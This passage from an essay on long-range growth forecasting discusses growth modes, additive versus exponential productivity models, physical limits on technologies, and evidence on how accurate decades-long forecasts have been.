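Readers also objected that a limit thousands of years away has no bearing on the present. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that he is trying to see the present as an observer billions of years old would. On that scale, modern growth has only just begun and can't last long. But three centuries of 2% growth would make the economy only about 380 times larger, which is not ruled out by the number of atoms available. His argument shows that growth must eventually stagnate, explode or collapse, but not that any of these will happen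 by 2300. An explosion would reach the limits much sooner. He calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years.

### A sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks an explosion within a century is plausible. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. For most of that time, people lived close to subsistence, so researchers can estimate output from population. He joined the modes with the formula

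(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x and y are the output of an old mode and a new one, each growing exponentially, and a sets how sharply one takes over from the other. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier stage for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
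| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |
| Next mode, if a past speed-up repeats | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140- to 250-fold |

He used how much the economy grew in earlier modes to estimate several possible dates for the next transition. Most fell in the second half of this century, but two, 1976 and 1996, had already passed. He suggested that computers able to replace most human labour, which other writers had predicted for the 2020s, might bring about the transition.

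The forecast rests on three speed-ups, one of which comes from comparing economies with brains. It also depends heavily on how the modes combine. When Hanson added four exponentials, the possible doubling times for the next mode ranged from about 18 days to four years. In the abstract of his later version, he concludes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode.

He tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, while the model he preferred predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

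We can already check what the models imply for recent growth, although a post on Overcoming Bias argues that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction because most of its readers will be dead before anyone can check it. In the preferred model, the industrial mode is still taking over, so growth should have risen from about 5% a year in 2000 to nearly 6% now. That would have made the world economy 3.8 times as large in 2025 as in 2000, but it became only about 2.4 times as large. The simple sum implies about threefold growth, which is also too high. Overestimating growth in the present mode is a bad sign for a model, but it doesn't rule out a new mode.

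Other researchers treat history as one continuous acceleration. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on the date in their paper's title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Their formula, roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until that date, did not overestimate population for the first thirty years. It gives 4.9 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. But for 2020 it gives 26 billion, more than three times the real number. When the date passed three weeks ago, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

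David Roodman's more recent model of economic output reaches infinity later this century. Open Philanthropy, which published his work, acknowledges the recent slowdown in innovation but notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts such as the European Enlightenment. The predicted date depends a lot on which period's growth rates are used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that extrapolating the rates from the years 0 to 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, while the rates from 500 to 1000 give one around 2100 and those from 1300 to 1950 give one in the late twentieth century.

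### Additive growth

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, believes that even ordinary exponential growth is the wrong model. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, compares two formulas for total factor productivity, A:

- exponential: A(t + τ) = A(t) × exp(gτ)
- additive: A(t + τ) = A(t) + bτ

In the exponential model, each year's gain is proportional to the level already reached. In the additive model, the gain is the same size every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the level rises.

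He fitted both models to American data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast 1984 to 2019. The additive model forecast productivity much more accurately. If productivity in 1947 is 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was a growth rate of 2.5% at first, but only 1.25% by the time productivity had doubled forty years later. On this view, the slowdown in productivity growth happened because a steady yearly gain is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

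To test whether the additive model had won by chance, he simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential. The additive model won by as much as it did in the real data in only about 2% of them, and in 4% of those in which growth happened to slow. It also forecast better than the exponential model in all 23 countries he examined. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, add that professional forecasters' predictions fit the additive model too.

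Forecasts over centuries depend heavily on whether growth is linear or exponential. Three hundred more years of linear gains at the American rate would raise productivity about 3.5-fold, while exponential growth at the post-war average of 1.36% a year would raise it about 57-fold.

But the additive model has the same weakness as the others when extended that far. Philippon finds that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The next three centuries could easily contain another such increase, and his method can't predict when it would come or how large it would be. If the yearly gain keeps increasing, the long-run path could still look roughly exponential. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* defends exponential growth as the normal expectation, citing long-lasting cases such as Moore's law. Such cases show that single technologies can grow exponentially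 for decades, but they don't establish how a whole economy grows.

Exponential improvements can even combine to produce growth that looks linear for decades. In the earlier example of a job split between travel and messages, both technologies improve at constant percentages. The number of jobs a worker can do per hour, starting from 1, is about 2.2 after ten years, 2.9 after twenty, 3.6 after thirty and 4.4 after forty. A forecaster with data from years ten to forty would probably draw a straight line and miss the upward curve that follows.

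### When a new technology can't help

People who expect progress to continue often argue that when one technology reaches its limits, a new one replaces it. Envelope curves are based on this reasoning, which has often been right. For example, the telegraph let overseas news travel faster than ships.

The defence fails when any machine doing the same job would face the same limit. For example, the speed of light limits the delay on a message whatever carries it. The amount of data one fibre can carry is only a limit on the device, since a company that needs more capacity can lay more fibres.

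Lighting has this kind of limit too. The 2.6% yearly growth in light per watt that Smil reported lasted 133 years, through the change from gas and candles to electric bulbs and then to LEDs. The best lamps now on sale produce a little over 200 lumens per watt, and no method of producing good white light can go much above 350. Another twenty years of growth at the old rate would close that gap, so the trend is close to its end.

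People can sometimes avoid a limit on one technology by using another with a different function, as when a video call replaces a trip. But someone who wants to hold a grandchild still has to travel, so a forecaster needs to work out what people want before deciding which limits apply.

### How accurate are forecasts over decades?

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found it difficult to learn much from them about long-range accuracy. Some forecasts were precise enough to score, such as one from 1972 that put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, when the true figure was about 370. Others were too vague. A 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 could be true or false depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

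Even precise forecasts often lacked a stated probability. Without one, we can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated or wildly overconfident. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, there was also usually no simple rival forecast for comparison. Many forecasters had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their predictions.

According to one reply to *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, feasibility is not a yes-or-no question, because some long-range forecasts are trivially easy and others are hopeless. This seems right, so an overall success rate is less useful than knowing which questions are easy.

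The best evidence comes from politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also forecast changes to national borders. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers once the 25 years were up. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

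| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: average frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The "average frequency" rows give every country the actual rate of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. People still beat this benchmark at 25 years on both subjects. Specialists did better than others on nuclear weapons, but expertise made no difference on borders. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years, compared with 52% from the others.

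Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They chose subjects that change slowly, the groups were small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the results depend on a few events. The researchers also projected the scores forward and found that, just after fifty years, border forecasts would be no better than always answering 50%, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that benchmark at a hundred years. But 50% is a very easy benchmark for rare events, and a projection from three points is subject to the usual doubts about extrapolation.

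They also tested whether people understood how risks add up. If an event has a probability f each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. Most forecasters who gave an event some chance of happening in the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The same mistake can make a technological trend look more likely to last than it is. If a trend has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has a 78% chance of lasting 25 years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and only a 5% chance of lasting three centuries. The fact that a trend has lasted 25 years is therefore weak evidence that it will last 300.

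### Bounds, scenarios and wide ranges

Forecasters can still narrow down the answers to some questions centuries ahead, especially for measures that are already close to a limit. The best cable carries a signal from London to New York in 29.5 milliseconds and light needs 18.6, so the figure for 2326 will be between the two unless the service gets worse. Forecasters have no similarly narrow range for capacity, because growth of 2% a year and growth of 10% would lead to results nearly seven billion times apart after three centuries.

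When a technology is not near a limit, forecasters can use the record of past technologies to set the range of a forecast, as Farmer and Lafond did for solar prices. Over a century, the range should also allow for changes in the rate of advance, based on how much rates have varied between periods and between similar technologies.

Physical limits can narrow the range of forecasts that past growth rates give, as batteries show. The energy batteries store per kilogram grew by about 1% a year before 1970 and 7% afterwards. Over the next century, the slower rate would give a 2.7-fold gain and the faster one about a thousandfold. Chemistry rules out the thousandfold gain. Lithium reacting with oxygen from the air, one of the most energetic combinations available, could in theory release about 11 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of lithium, nearly 40 times what a good battery cell holds now. At the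 faster rate, batteries would reach that limit in about fifty years. A forecast of a 3-fold to 40-fold gain is wide, but much better than extrapolating either rate alone. Something other than a chemical battery could still exceed the upper limit.

The plausible paths for the whole economy differ too much for a single range to be useful, so it is better to describe separate scenarios, such as Karnofsky's stagnation, explosion and collapse. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that we should give some probability to growth speeding up greatly again, because it has done so before and nobody fully understands why. This limited understanding is also a reason to give some probability to a long slowdown.

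Averaging the scenarios would hide how far apart they are. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to 380-fold growth over three centuries and a 10% chance to millionfold growth. The average is about 100,000-fold, which matches neither scenario.
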